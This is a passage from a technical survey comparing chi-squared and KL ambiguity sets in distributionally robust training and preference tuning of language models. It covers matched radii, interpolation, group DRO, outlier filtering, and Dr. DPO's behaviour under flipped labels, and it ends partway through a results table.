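worst-case loss over the KL ball = m + √(2ρ)·s + (ρ/3)·s·γ + terms of order ρ^(3/2).

Lam (2013) proves this result in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, assuming that the losses are not all equal and that E_P[exp(ηℓ)] is finite for η near zero. The second condition always holds in a finite batch.

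When the KL radius is set to ρ/2 to match a chi-squared radius of ρ, the KL worst case becomes m + √ρ·s + (ρ/6)·s·γ. The first two terms are exactly the chi-squared formula, so at small matched radii the two sets nearly coincide and differ mainly through the skewness term. The table shows this check for the batch of five, whose skewness is 1.36.

| Chi-squared radius / KL radius | Chi-squared worst case | m + √ρ·s | KL worst case | KL expansion |
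|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.05 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 1 / 0.5 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.16 | 2.25 |
| 2 / 1 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 2.65 | 2.90 |
| 4 / 2 | 3.00 | 3.04 | 3.00 | 3.96 |

At the smallest radii, the expansion slightly overstates the gap between the sets (0.023 against a true 0.020). By a KL radius of 1, it approximates the KL worst case poorly, though it still correctly ranks it above the chi-squared worst case. In the last row, both balls contain the distribution with all its weight on the hardest example, so the sets have the same worst case again.

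KL gives the lower worst case when the long tail is on the low-loss side. For example, the losses 0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 have the same standard deviation as the previous example but the opposite skewness. Their worst-case loss is 2.32 under chi-squared with a radius of 0.1, and 2.30 under KL with a radius of 0.05.

### Matched radii for other divergences

The factor of two between the radii comes from the curvature of the function f that defines each divergence. Near w = 1,

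f(w) ≈ f′(1)(w − 1) + ½f″(1)(w − 1)².

The linear term averages to zero because the weights average to one, so the divergence is about ½f″(1) times the chi-squared divergence. A small f-divergence ball of radius ½f″(1)·ρ therefore has the same effect as a chi-squared ball of radius ρ. For KL, f″(1) = 1, so the matching radius is ρ/2.

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, make this precise for every convex f that is three times differentiable near 1. They scale each f so that f″(1) = 2, which puts all the divergences on the chi-squared scale, and set the radius to r/n for a sample of n examples. The worst-case loss is then m + √(r/n)·s plus an error that shrinks faster than 1/√n, as long as the losses have finite variance. With further conditions on the loss function and a bounded set of parameters, the expansion holds for all models at once, so it can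 describe training as well as the evaluation of one fixed model.

Their result also covers the likelihood set, which is defined by the KL divergence with the nominal distribution placed first. Swapping the two distributions therefore makes no difference to first order, but it does change the next term. Repeating the calculation above for the likelihood set gives a skewness term twice as large.

When the radius shrinks as 1/n, the standard-deviation term falls as 1/√n and the skewness term as 1/n, so the choice of divergence matters less as data accumulates. With a fixed radius, the difference between the sets remains.

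### A radius that shrinks with the sample

A shrinking radius suits a developer who expects the users to resemble the training data and only wants to guard against sampling error. Duchi and colleagues show how to choose the radius. With a chi-squared radius of 2.71/n, the lowest worst-case loss any model achieves on the sample is an upper limit on the lowest average loss any model could achieve on the population. This limit holds with about 95% confidence in large samples, provided the best model is unique. Since √2.71 is about 1.645, it is the textbook one-sided confidence limit, m + 1.645·s/√n, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the loss on the sample.

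For 10,000 examples this radius is 0.00027, and for one of Jin and colleagues' batches of 256 responses it is about 0.011. They use a chi-squared radius of 0.1, which would suit a sample of 27. Their ball is therefore much larger than sampling error alone requires, which makes sense for a method meant to handle changes in the prompts.

Duchi and Namkoong ask whether minimising the worst-case loss over such a ball also trains a better model. Let R(θ) be a model's average loss on the population and Var(θ) the variance of its losses there. They set the radius to 2a/n, where a larger a gives more confidence, and assume that all losses lie between 0 and M. For linear models with d parameters, the trained model θ̂ then satisfies

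R(θ̂) ≤ min over θ of { R(θ) + 2√(2a·Var(θ)/n) } + 11Ma/n

with high probability, provided a is large compared with d·log n. The last term is useful only if n is in turn much larger than d·log n, a condition that a language model with billions of parameters does not come close to meeting.

If some model with the lowest possible average loss also has almost no variance in its loss, the square-root term in the bound nearly disappears and the excess loss falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, up to logarithms. Standard guarantees for ordinary training have M·R(θ) in place of the variance, so they give this fast rate when the best model's loss is close to zero. The robust guarantee also gives it when the best model's loss is sizeable but about the same on every example.

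Comparing these upper bounds does not prove that ordinary training does worse. To show that it can, Duchi and Namkoong construct an example they call "admittedly contrived". The task is to estimate the median of a variable that takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and the loss is defined so that the correct answer, 0, has zero loss on every observation. For samples of at least 20, the excess loss of ordinary training is at least 1/√n with probability at least 8.8%. The robust method's excess loss is at most 45·log n/n with probability at least 1 − 4/n. The robust method's upper bound falls below ordinary training's lower bound only once n reaches about 330,000, so the example shows that the rates differ but is little guide to samples of ordinary size.

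They also prove that the robust method does little worse than ordinary training when ordinary training already converges quickly. Suppose the loss is convex and the population loss rises at least quadratically as the parameters move away from a unique optimum. Ordinary training then has an excess loss of order d·log(n/d)/n, and the robust method matches this rate if a is at most about d·log(n/d). The drawback in large samples is a small bias in the parameters. This bias depends on how quickly the standard deviation of the losses changes near the optimum, and is zero in linear regression with a correct model and Gaussian noise.

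Their experiments used much larger balls than this theory assumes. One task was to predict whether an HIV enzyme would cut a given protein, using a logistic classifier and 6,590 examples, 1,360 of them positive. At a setting equivalent to a chi-squared radius of about 3.4, the test error on the rare positive class fell from 18.8% to 14.7%, while that on the common class rose only from 3.2% to 3.3%. A radius of 0.034 already cut the rare-class error to 17.0%, but even that radius is over 70 times the sampling radius of 2.71/n.

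A large ball should raise the average loss in exchange for better results on hard examples, and the average test loss did rise, from 0.17 to 0.30. The overall classification error fell at the same time, which Duchi and Namkoong could not explain. In a second experiment, on news articles, a radius of about 2.5 raised recall for economics articles from 68% to 77% and lowered precision from 89% to 87%. At a radius of about 25, precision fell to 75%. The benefit in both experiments looks more like protection for a rare group than a more accurate estimate of the average loss.

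### A radius that stays fixed

Protecting against a change in the population requires a radius that does not shrink as n grows, the case studied in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018). With a shrinking radius, the robust method approaches the same model as ordinary training, but with a fixed radius it approaches the model with the lowest worst-case loss on the population. That model may have a higher average loss than the one from ordinary training, and more data will not remove the difference.

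Learning this target can take more data if f grows slowly for large weights. If f(t) grows like t^k with k > 1, the excess worst-case loss falls as n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), up to a logarithm, where k* = k/(k − 1). Duchi and Namkoong prove that, in general, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. For the chi-squared set, k = 2 and the rate is the usual 1/√n. With k = 1.25, the rate would be n^(−1/5), and halving the excess loss would take about 32 times as much data instead of four times. A slowly growing f allows very large weights, so the worst case can depend on rare examples that a sample may contain only once or not at all.

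KL corresponds to the limit k = 1, which their finite-sample theorem does not cover. The worst-case loss over a chi-squared ball around the population is finite whenever the losses have finite variance. Over a KL ball, it is finite only if E_P[exp(ηℓ)] is finite for some η > 0. If the loss were log-normal, for example, the chi-squared worst case would be finite and the KL worst case infinite at every radius. A developer would not see this in any one sample, since the worst case over a sample never exceeds its highest loss. They would instead see the worst-case loss keep rising as the dataset grew.

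KL can still be used. When the losses are bounded, the chi-squared and KL worst cases are both finite, and the DPO loss grows only about linearly as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. But KL responds more strongly than chi-squared to a long tail. This adds only a small skewness term at small radii, but it can cause a serious estimation problem when the radius is fixed and the tail is heavy.

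### How this differs from weight decay and the reference penalty

Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters, which pulls every parameter towards zero regardless of the data. The standard-deviation penalty depends on the parameters only through the losses, so two models with the same losses receive the same penalty even if one has much larger parameters. For linear models with unrestricted parameters, changing the units of a feature therefore leaves the robust model's predictions the same, as Duchi and Namkoong note in their 2016 paper. The predictions would change under weight decay.

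The KL penalty towards the reference model depends on how far the model's output probabilities have moved, whether or not the move agrees with the labels. If DPO gives every pair a margin of 2, every loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. The losses then have zero standard deviation, so neither ambiguity set adds anything, but the KL penalty is positive because the model has moved away from the reference. If the margin is instead 2 on half the pairs and −2 on the other half, the model may be about as far from the reference, but the losses have a standard deviation of 1, and a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 adds 0.32 to the average loss.

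Under DPO, both penalties start at zero. A small step away from the reference model lowers the average loss by half the average margin and raises the standard deviation of the loss from zero to half that of the margins. As long as the chi-squared formula is exact, the step lowers the worst-case loss only if the average margin is more than √ρ times the standard deviation of the margins (0.32 times at a radius of ρ = 0.1). Robust training therefore penalises small, uneven improvements, and the penalty is largest relative to the gain where the margins vary most across pairs.

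A KL method with a fixed temperature τ has no such threshold. Its objective is approximately m + s²/(2τ), which penalises the variance instead of the standard deviation, and the variance is negligible after a small step.

### Can training cheat by raising the loss on easy examples?

Losses become more equal when the high ones fall or the low ones rise. If a penalty on spread rewarded raising the low losses, it would make a model's good answers worse without improving the others.

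The formula m + √ρ·s does have this flaw at large radii, because it can give the easiest examples negative weights.

The exact worst-case loss does not have this flaw for either set. Every distribution in the ball gives each example a nonnegative weight, so raising one example's loss while the others stay the same cannot lower the expected loss under any of these distributions, and therefore cannot lower the maximum.

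*An Axiomatic Analysis of Distributionally Robust Optimization with q-Norm Ambiguity Sets* (Izunaga, Kurihara and colleagues, 2025) studies robust estimates of category frequencies and shows that requiring nonnegative probabilities adds extra amounts to the losses in the regulariser. For the chi-squared ball on a sample, this means that the exact worst case is the lowest value the formula m + √ρ·s can reach when any of the losses may be hypothetically raised. In the batch of five at radius 2, raising the lowest loss from 0.2 to 0.31 reduces the formula from 2.442 to 2.441, which is the exact worst case. The exact objective already includes any reduction available from raising the losses on easy examples, so actually raising them in training cannot reduce it further.

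The problem can affect Jin and colleagues' method because they train on the formula. Their loss comes from PPO, where a very low loss generally belongs to a segment that turned out much better than expected. A negative weight would therefore push the model away from some of its best outputs. At their radius, if the losses were normally distributed, one or two segments would have negative weights in a batch of 2,048, the largest their settings allow. Those weights would be only slightly negative, so the damage is probably small, but it would grow with the radius. Setting negative weights to zero and rescaling the rest would remove the problem.

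A weaker version of the objection applies even to the exact worst case. Training will raise the loss on easy examples if that lowers the loss on hard ones, and this can be a bad trade. Duchi and Namkoong give an example in which slightly more than half the observations equal B, the rest equal −B, and the loss is the distance between the estimate and the observation. An estimate of B gives a loss of zero on the majority and 2B on the minority, while an estimate of 0 gives a loss of B on every observation. The second estimate has a slightly higher average loss but no variance, and the robust method can select it.

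Preference data can produce the same pattern. Suppose many annotators judge one comparison, 60% prefer the first response, and DPO trains on their labels. Ordinary DPO moves the model to a margin of 0.41 in favour of the first response. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 contains an even split, so robust DPO leaves the margin at zero, as it does for any majority up to about 65%. With a majority of 80%, the worst case in the ball is a majority of 67%, and the robust margin is 0.72 instead of 1.39. The smaller margin raises users' average loss from 0.50 to 0.54 if they really do split 80 to 20, but it is the right margin if they split 67 to 33.

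## Does the effect survive in large neural networks?

Robust training accepts a higher loss on some examples in exchange for a lower loss on others. This trade-off may disappear in a large network, which can have enough parameters to fit every training example almost exactly. If every loss is zero, every weighted average of the losses is also zero, so the same model minimises both the ordinary and the worst-case objective. This perfect fit, called interpolation, is the main theoretical reason to doubt that either ambiguity set makes much difference in a large model.

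### Where training ends when the model fits everything

A large network can usually fit the same data in many ways, but Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, under certain conditions, reweighting does not steer it towards a solution that does better on new data. Their theorems cover every method that weights the examples at each step and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, including ordinary training and training with a KL or chi-squared ball.

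The argument is simplest for a linear model with a squared loss and more parameters than examples. The gradient on each example is a multiple of that example's input vector, so no matter how the example weights change during training, the parameters move from their starting point by a linear combination of the n input vectors. If those vectors are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all n examples, and any method that drives the training loss to zero must reach that solution.

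When a model is trained on two examples whose input vectors have length one and are at right angles, the weights on the examples affect how quickly each error shrinks, but not where training ends. With a learning rate of 0.1 and half the weight on each example, both errors shrink to 7.7% of their initial size after 50 steps. With 90% of the weight on the first example, its error shrinks to 0.9% and the other only to 61%. After 1,000 steps, both errors are below 0.01% under either weighting, and the two resulting models are practically identical.

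Zhai and colleagues confirmed this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, training with fixed example weights, and a robust method all converged to the same parameters.

They then extend the theorem to very wide, fully connected networks. In a wide enough network, each parameter barely moves during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear model. At any test point, the difference between its output and that of an ordinarily trained network shrinks to zero as the width grows. The proof assumes a small learning rate and weights on the training examples that settle at positive values.

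Chi-squared weights can be exactly zero, but this probably doesn't exempt the chi-squared set from the objection, because an example gets zero weight only while its loss is among the lowest in the batch. If training pushes the other losses below it, the example regains its weight, so a model that ends up fitting every example is unlikely to ignore it permanently. KL weights are always positive, and at a fixed temperature they become equal again as the losses approach zero. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer one set over the other.

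Penalising the distance from the starting parameters helps only if the penalty is strong enough to stop the model from fitting the training data. If the training loss still falls below some small ε, the outputs stay within order √ε of those from ordinary training without a penalty. On the six digits, all three methods produced the same model with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10 they produced different models, but the training loss no longer reached zero.

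DPO uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−t)) for a margin t, which approaches zero but never reaches it. When a linear model is trained on this loss, its parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the classifier whose smallest margin is as large as possible. The weights again have no influence on this direction. For wide networks, the proof needs a penalty to keep the parameters finite, and the result is weaker. It guarantees agreement with the largest-margin classifier only at test points where that classifier is confident enough. Reducing the training loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the required confidence by only about a third.

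### Why a robust loss may not change the errors

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, raise a separate objection that applies to small models as well. Developers train a classifier on a smooth loss but often judge it by its error rate, which counts a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0. The worst case then moves weight from right answers to wrong ones, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate. For example, with a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1, an ordinary error rate of 10% gives a worst-case rate of 19.5%, and 12% gives 22.3%.

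The model with the lower error rate thus also has the lower worst-case error rate, unless both worst cases are 100%. Hu and colleagues prove this for f-divergence balls in general, including KL. A developer will therefore choose the same settings by worst-case error rate as by ordinary error rate.

In the earlier dataset with 10% Spanish pairs, suppose one model gets every Spanish pair wrong and every English pair right, and another gets a random tenth of the pairs in each language wrong. Only the first model fails Spanish-speaking users, but both have a worst-case error rate of 19.5% because the ball can reweight any example freely.

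By a second theorem, robust training on a smooth loss leads to the same decisions as ordinary training when data is unlimited and the model is completely flexible, though its confidence may differ. In the earlier example of many annotators judging one comparison, robust DPO shrinks the margin, to zero if the radius is large enough, but never reverses it to favour the minority's choice. This is more of a problem for a reward model, which developers often score by how many pairs it ranks correctly, than for a language model that samples its responses, because the margin affects how often the language model produces each response.

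With limited data and any single-output network, a stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training on a steeper loss, whose shape follows from the weight formulas. For the DPO loss with η = 1, the KL weights produce 1 + e^(−t), which grows exponentially as the model becomes more confidently wrong. With the cutoff c at zero, the chi-squared weights produce half the square of the DPO loss, which grows only quadratically. With these settings, a pair with a margin of −5 gets 75 times the weight of a pair with a margin of zero under KL, and 7 times under chi-squared. The actual η and c depend on the radius and the other losses in the batch, but Hu and colleagues expect any steeper loss to make training more sensitive to outliers.

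They tested linear classifiers on eight datasets with both divergences. In all 12 comparisons, robust training raised the ordinary error rate more with the KL ball than with the chi-squared ball. On satellite images, for instance, KL raised it from 25.2% to 30.8%, and chi-squared raised it from 25.1% to 26.7%. But both balls had a radius of 0.5, and a KL radius of 0.5 matches a chi-squared radius of 1. The KL set was therefore larger, and the experiment can't separate the effect of its size from that of the divergence.

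Their remedy is to restrict the ball to reweightings of whole groups of examples. On census records, a KL ball over the two classes cut the worst-case error rate over the groups from 30.4% to 19.1%, but raised the ordinary error rate from 15.3% to 18.7%.

### Group DRO and early stopping

Group DRO uses an ambiguity set that contains every mixture of a few groups the developer defines in advance, so the worst case is the group with the highest average loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used group DRO to fine-tune large pretrained networks that can fit all their training data.

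The experiments used an image model on two sets of photographs and the language model BERT on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in MultiNLI often contain words such as "never", and a model that relies on this clue fails when a sentence contains a negation but does follow. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples are like this. In the photographs, the rarest groups are waterbirds on land and blond men. The table gives the test accuracy on the worst group.

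| Task | Training | Ordinary | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Birds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Faces | Standard, to convergence | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Faces | Strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Faces | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard, to convergence | 65.7% | 66.4% |
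| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

In the standard runs, every model classified at least 99% of its worst group's training examples correctly. Group DRO then made no difference on the faces and almost none on MultiNLI, as the interpolation objection predicts. On the birds, however, group DRO gained 17 points even with perfect training accuracy, so real networks evidently do not always behave like the very wide ones in the theorems.

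With early stopping, group DRO had a large advantage on all three tasks. On MultiNLI, it gained 11.7 points of accuracy on the worst group and lost 1.4 points on average. A stronger weight penalty worked well for the image model but did not help BERT.

The weights also had to adapt during training. Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately and found that giving every MultiNLI group the same fixed total weight produced a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. The fixed weights seem to have overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

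These results do not carry over directly to a KL or chi-squared ball around individual examples, because Group DRO uses groups defined in advance, while the worst-case weights in the ball depend only on the examples' losses.

### Unusual sentences and outliers

An experiment that trained language models from scratch shows what can go wrong without groups. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on a mixture of Yelp reviews and news, then tested them on reviews alone. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. With ordinary training, perplexity was 32 when the training data contained only reviews and 43 when news made up 90% of the training sentences.

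Their ambiguity set uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), which caps every weight at 1/α, so the worst case is the average loss over the hardest fraction α of the data. Applied to individual sentences with α = 0.2, it pushed perplexity above 80, because the hardest fifth can consist entirely of broken sentences that no user would write.

Two changes turned this into an improvement. Oren and colleagues automatically sorted the sentences into ten topics and reweighted only whole topics. They also subtracted an estimate of each topic's inherent unpredictability from its loss, because training otherwise concentrated on news, which is harder to predict than reviews however good the model is. With these changes, perplexity was 5.5 points lower than with ordinary training on the same mixture. On hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, the improvement was about 4 points.

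Putting all the weight on a fifth of the data takes a chi-squared radius of 4 or a KL radius of 1.61, so this set was much larger than the one in Jin and colleagues, which had a chi-squared radius of 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning has the same problem, though, because a response can have a high loss only because there are many good ways to write it. DPO is less exposed to this problem because its loss measures the change from the reference model's probabilities, which serve as a kind of baseline.

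*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested CVaR and chi-squared sets on classification and traced much of their poor performance to outliers. On a criminal reoffending dataset of 5,049 training examples, both robust methods did worse than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated between epochs. Removing the 1,000 examples that ordinary models fitted worst made robust training accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels then hurt robust training badly but ordinary training only slightly.

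The method, DORO, drops the examples with the highest losses, a small fraction ε of each batch, and computes the worst case over the rest. The table gives its results for BERT, trained for five epochs to classify online comments in the CivilComments dataset as toxic or not. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals from five runs.

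| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.0% ± 0.2 | 64.6% ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 89.1% ± 0.8 | 63.9% ± 4.4 |
| CVaR with DORO | 90.5% ± 0.7 | 68.0% ± 2.1 |
| Chi-squared | 90.1% ± 0.9 | 65.6% ± 1.5 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 90.1% ± 1.1 | 67.2% ± 2.5 |

The plain chi-squared set gained about one point on the worst group, well within the uncertainty, and lost two points in average performance. These results may be too favorable, because Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the best model and settings. They found it very hard to choose a model without those labels. They did not test a KL set.

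The chi-squared set helped much more on photographs of faces, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 53.9% to 67.8% but cut average accuracy from 95.0% to 83.9%. Average test accuracy also fluctuated between epochs, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, compared with 0.7 for ordinary training and 1.6 with DORO. The runs that measured this variation used a chi-squared radius of about 5.4 in the convention used here, 54 times the radius Jin and colleagues used, so training with a small radius may be far more stable.

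Filtering can also discard rare but valid examples. On the face images, DORO worked best when it dropped 0.5% of each batch, and dropping too many examples reduced both average and worst-group accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) notes that DORO has no convergence guarantee and shows that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

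### Does fine-tuning meet the conditions?

Developers usually fine-tune a language model for only a few epochs, because average accuracy levels off quickly, so ordinary practice is closer to the early-stopped runs in Sagawa and colleagues than to their runs to convergence. The training loss on the hardest examples is a better guide to which case applies than the number of epochs, since a large model might fit a small dataset within a few passes. BERT, trained in the ordinary way on MultiNLI and stopped early, still misclassified 21% of the worst group's training examples, so reweighting the examples could still change what the model learned.

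Early stopping may not be enough on harder problems. Zhai and colleagues point to two large benchmark studies in which robust methods brought no significant improvement in real applications, even with early stopping.

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, formed as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Two such corrections in each of 32 layers total 4.2 million parameters, many more than the number of pairs in a typical preference dataset. Having more parameters than pairs does not prove that the model can fit every pair, but it does mean that low rank alone does not answer the interpolation objection.

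The fact that the DPO loss never reaches zero is not an answer either, because small changes per token can bring it close to zero. A loss of 0.01 requires a margin of 4.6. With β = 0.1, tuning must then raise the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by 46. Spread over two responses of 200 tokens each, that is a change of only about 0.12 per token.

Graded labels prevent interpolation. If 90% of annotators prefer one response, no model can reduce the expected loss on that pair below 0.33, so the weights can keep influencing the result. However, the minimum loss is highest for evenly split pairs, at 0.69, so a robust method may keep emphasising pairs on which the model can no longer improve. Oren and colleagues had a similar problem with news.

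The theorems fit reinforcement learning least well because they assume a fixed training set, while Jin and colleagues train on freshly generated responses. As a related safeguard, their chi-squared loss adds a small constant δ to the variance before taking the square root, which keeps the gradient finite when the losses are nearly equal. Once the variance falls well below δ, the penalty becomes proportional to the variance and soon has almost no effect.

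Fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained model, whereas the theory assumes a randomly initialised network. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point, and they recommend pretraining on large datasets as one way to improve robustness. A fine-tuned model has already had that benefit, so an ambiguity set has to improve on the robustness pretraining provides.

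### Experiments since 2025

Recent work reports gains, mostly in preference tuning. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal and Sasnauskas (2025) developed robust versions of reward-model training, the policy optimisation that follows it, and DPO. They trained on the Unified-Feedback preference collection and tested on two others. The robust reward models were more accurate on average, markedly so on some tasks such as reasoning, and the robust policy methods also improved. These results are evidence that reweighting can still have an effect in large models, although the test prompts differed from the training data, and no chi-squared or KL ball around a training sample includes new prompts.

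*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a robust method called DoRA (unrelated to the low-rank method of the same name). When the Mistral language model was trained with DoRA on dialogue and summarisation, its loss curves settled as steadily as those of a DPO baseline. Steady losses are weak evidence of robustness, because in Zhai and colleagues' reoffending experiment the robust losses also fell smoothly while test accuracy fluctuated.

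We know of no experiment that compares KL and chi-squared sets at matched radii in supervised or low-rank fine-tuning. The closest supervised fine-tuning experiment is the CivilComments test, which used a chi-squared set but no KL set. Hu and colleagues tested both, but on linear models and with a larger KL set. Jin and colleagues tested both on language models, but with reinforcement learning and a KL set much smaller than the matched one.

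## Which set copes better with wrong preference labels?

A worst-case objective gives more weight to pairs with high losses, and a wrong preference label usually causes a high loss. A chi-squared or KL ball around the training pairs therefore tends to give mislabelled pairs more weight. Dr. DPO tries to avoid this by lowering the weight of high-loss pairs, while DPO-PRO tries to avoid it by leaving the weights unchanged and putting a small ambiguity set around each label.

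### A wrong label looks like a hard pair

Suppose the model favours the better of two responses by a margin of t. The DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−t)) if the label is right and log(1 + e^t) if it is wrong, so a wrong label raises the loss by exactly t. The larger the margin, the more a mislabelled pair looks like one the model has not yet learned.

If the margin is the same on every pair, the losses take only two values, so the calculation for the Spanish pairs applies unchanged. The table shows the largest share of the total weight that pairs with wrong labels can receive at matched radii.

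| Wrong labels in the data | Chi-squared, ρ = 0.1 | KL, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.5% | 20.7% |
| 20% | 32.6% | 33.5% |
| 40% | 55.5% | 55.7% |

In the last row, the wrong labels have more than half the weight, so the model learns nothing from the labels, as in the earlier example of a 60% majority.

The two sets barely differ when errors are this common. But when a single pair in a thousand is mislabeled, the KL ball allows about twice as much weight on that pair as the chi-squared ball does, as shown earlier. Chi-squared is therefore somewhat safer among worst-case sets around whole pairs.

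*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the worst case in robust DPO concentrates on high-loss pairs, and lists systematically wrong labels among the method's limitations. But extra weight on high-loss pairs can help when the errors are systematic rather than random. If most annotators prefer longer answers regardless of quality, the model will learn that preference, and the high-loss pairs will be the ones that careful annotators labelled correctly.

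### Dr. DPO takes the favourable case

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, present Dr. DPO as a version of DPO that is robust over a KL ball. Its loss is

L = −β′ · log E_P[exp(h/β′)],

where β′ is a fixed temperature and h = log σ(margin) is the log-probability the model assigns to the label. Since h is the negative of the DPO loss ℓ, the gradient weights each pair by

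w = exp(−ℓ/β′) / E_P[exp(−ℓ/β′)].

The exponent is negative, so a higher loss means a lower weight. Jin and colleagues instead weight by exp(+ηℓ), as the worst case over a KL ball requires, and so do Xu and colleagues in their KL version of DPO.

The sign comes from how Wu and colleagues set up the problem. They define DRO in the usual way, as a maximum over a loss, but for Dr. DPO they take the maximum of h over the ball. A high h means that the model fits the label well, so this picks out the distribution on which the model does best. Setting η = −1/β′ in the identity behind the KL dual confirms it:

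−β′ · log E_P[exp(−ℓ/β′)] = min over Q of { E_Q[ℓ] + β′ · KL(Q ‖ P) }.

Dr. DPO thus minimises a favourable-case loss. The average loss always lies between this and the worst-case loss. The favourable case is easy to mistake for the worst case because the two have the same form. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) shows that the distributions with the highest and lowest expected loss in a KL ball are both exponential reweightings of the nominal distribution.

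A toy example in the Dr. DPO paper shows that its method gives more weight to pairs with lower loss. The example has a correctly labelled pair with a loss of 0.1 and a flipped pair with a loss of 1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the correct pair gets a weight of about 2.0 and the flipped pair about 0.0. Wu and colleagues describe this as a worst-case distribution, but the weighted average loss is 0.1, compared with 0.55 under equal weights. The true worst case at that temperature would put nearly all the weight on the flipped pair and have an average loss close to 1.0.

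The same sign undermines Dr. DPO's theoretical guarantee. The theorem is meant to bound the loss under an ideal distribution, but its proof instead puts an upper bound on the expected log-likelihood h. An upper bound on how well the model fits doesn't rule out a bad fit, and training on the Dr. DPO loss raises this bound.

Dr. DPO is still a sensible way to handle wrong labels when most of the pairs that contradict the model's current ranking are mislabeled. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method's purpose as reducing the influence of these contradicting pairs, and derives weights proportional to the model's probability for the label raised to the power 1/β′. DORO similarly drops the highest losses in classification.

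### Why this resists random flips

At the default setting, β′ = 1, Dr. DPO's loss is −log E_P[σ(margin)], so training maximises the average probability that the model assigns to the labels. Ordinary DPO maximises the average log-probability, which falls without limit as the model becomes more confident in an answer that the label contradicts. This difference should help Dr. DPO cope with wrong labels.

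Now flip each label at random with probability ε. If the model gave the original label a probability of s, the expected probability of the new label is

(1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s) = ε + (1 − 2ε)s.

For any flip rate ε below one half, the average on the noisy labels rises with s, the average on clean labels, so the same model maximises both. The developer does not need to know ε. The result is exact for the whole dataset and approximate for small batches, and it requires the flip rate to be the same on every pair.

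DPO gives a pair with a margin of −5 about twice the gradient weight of a pair with a margin of zero. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 gives it about 1/38 the weight of the zero-margin pair, because it treats a pair the model gets badly wrong as probably mislabeled.

Dr. DPO is a poor defence against preference shift because it gives less weight to pairs with high losses. Suppose the loss is 0.2 on every English pair and 1.2 on every Spanish pair, and Spanish pairs make up 10% of the data. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 lowers the Spanish share of the weight to 3.9%, while a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 raises it to 19.5%.

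Dr. DPO also exaggerates majorities. When 60% of annotators choose one response, its optimal margin is 0.81 with β′ = 2, compared with 0.41 for ordinary DPO, and infinite with β′ = 1. Exaggerating the majority is right if the other 40% clicked the wrong button, but if they have different tastes, the model ignores them.

A favourable-case method could also use a chi-squared ball. Its weights would be proportional to (c − ℓ)₊, so pairs with losses above a cutoff c would get no weight. In the earlier batch of five losses (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 3.0), the hardest example drops out at a chi-squared radius of 0.26, while the matched KL radius of 0.13 leaves it with 3.7% of the weight. The chi-squared version might be better at filtering out wrong labels, but it seems to be untested in preference tuning.

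### Dr. DPO with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's HH dataset of about 170,000 dialogues. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses at random in up to 40% of the training pairs and kept β′ at 1. Preference accuracy is the share of test pairs that the tuned model ranks correctly. The win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's response to the one the dataset marks as preferred.

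| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Accuracy, 10% | 62.3% | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| Accuracy, 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy, 30% | 58.5% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
| Accuracy, 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
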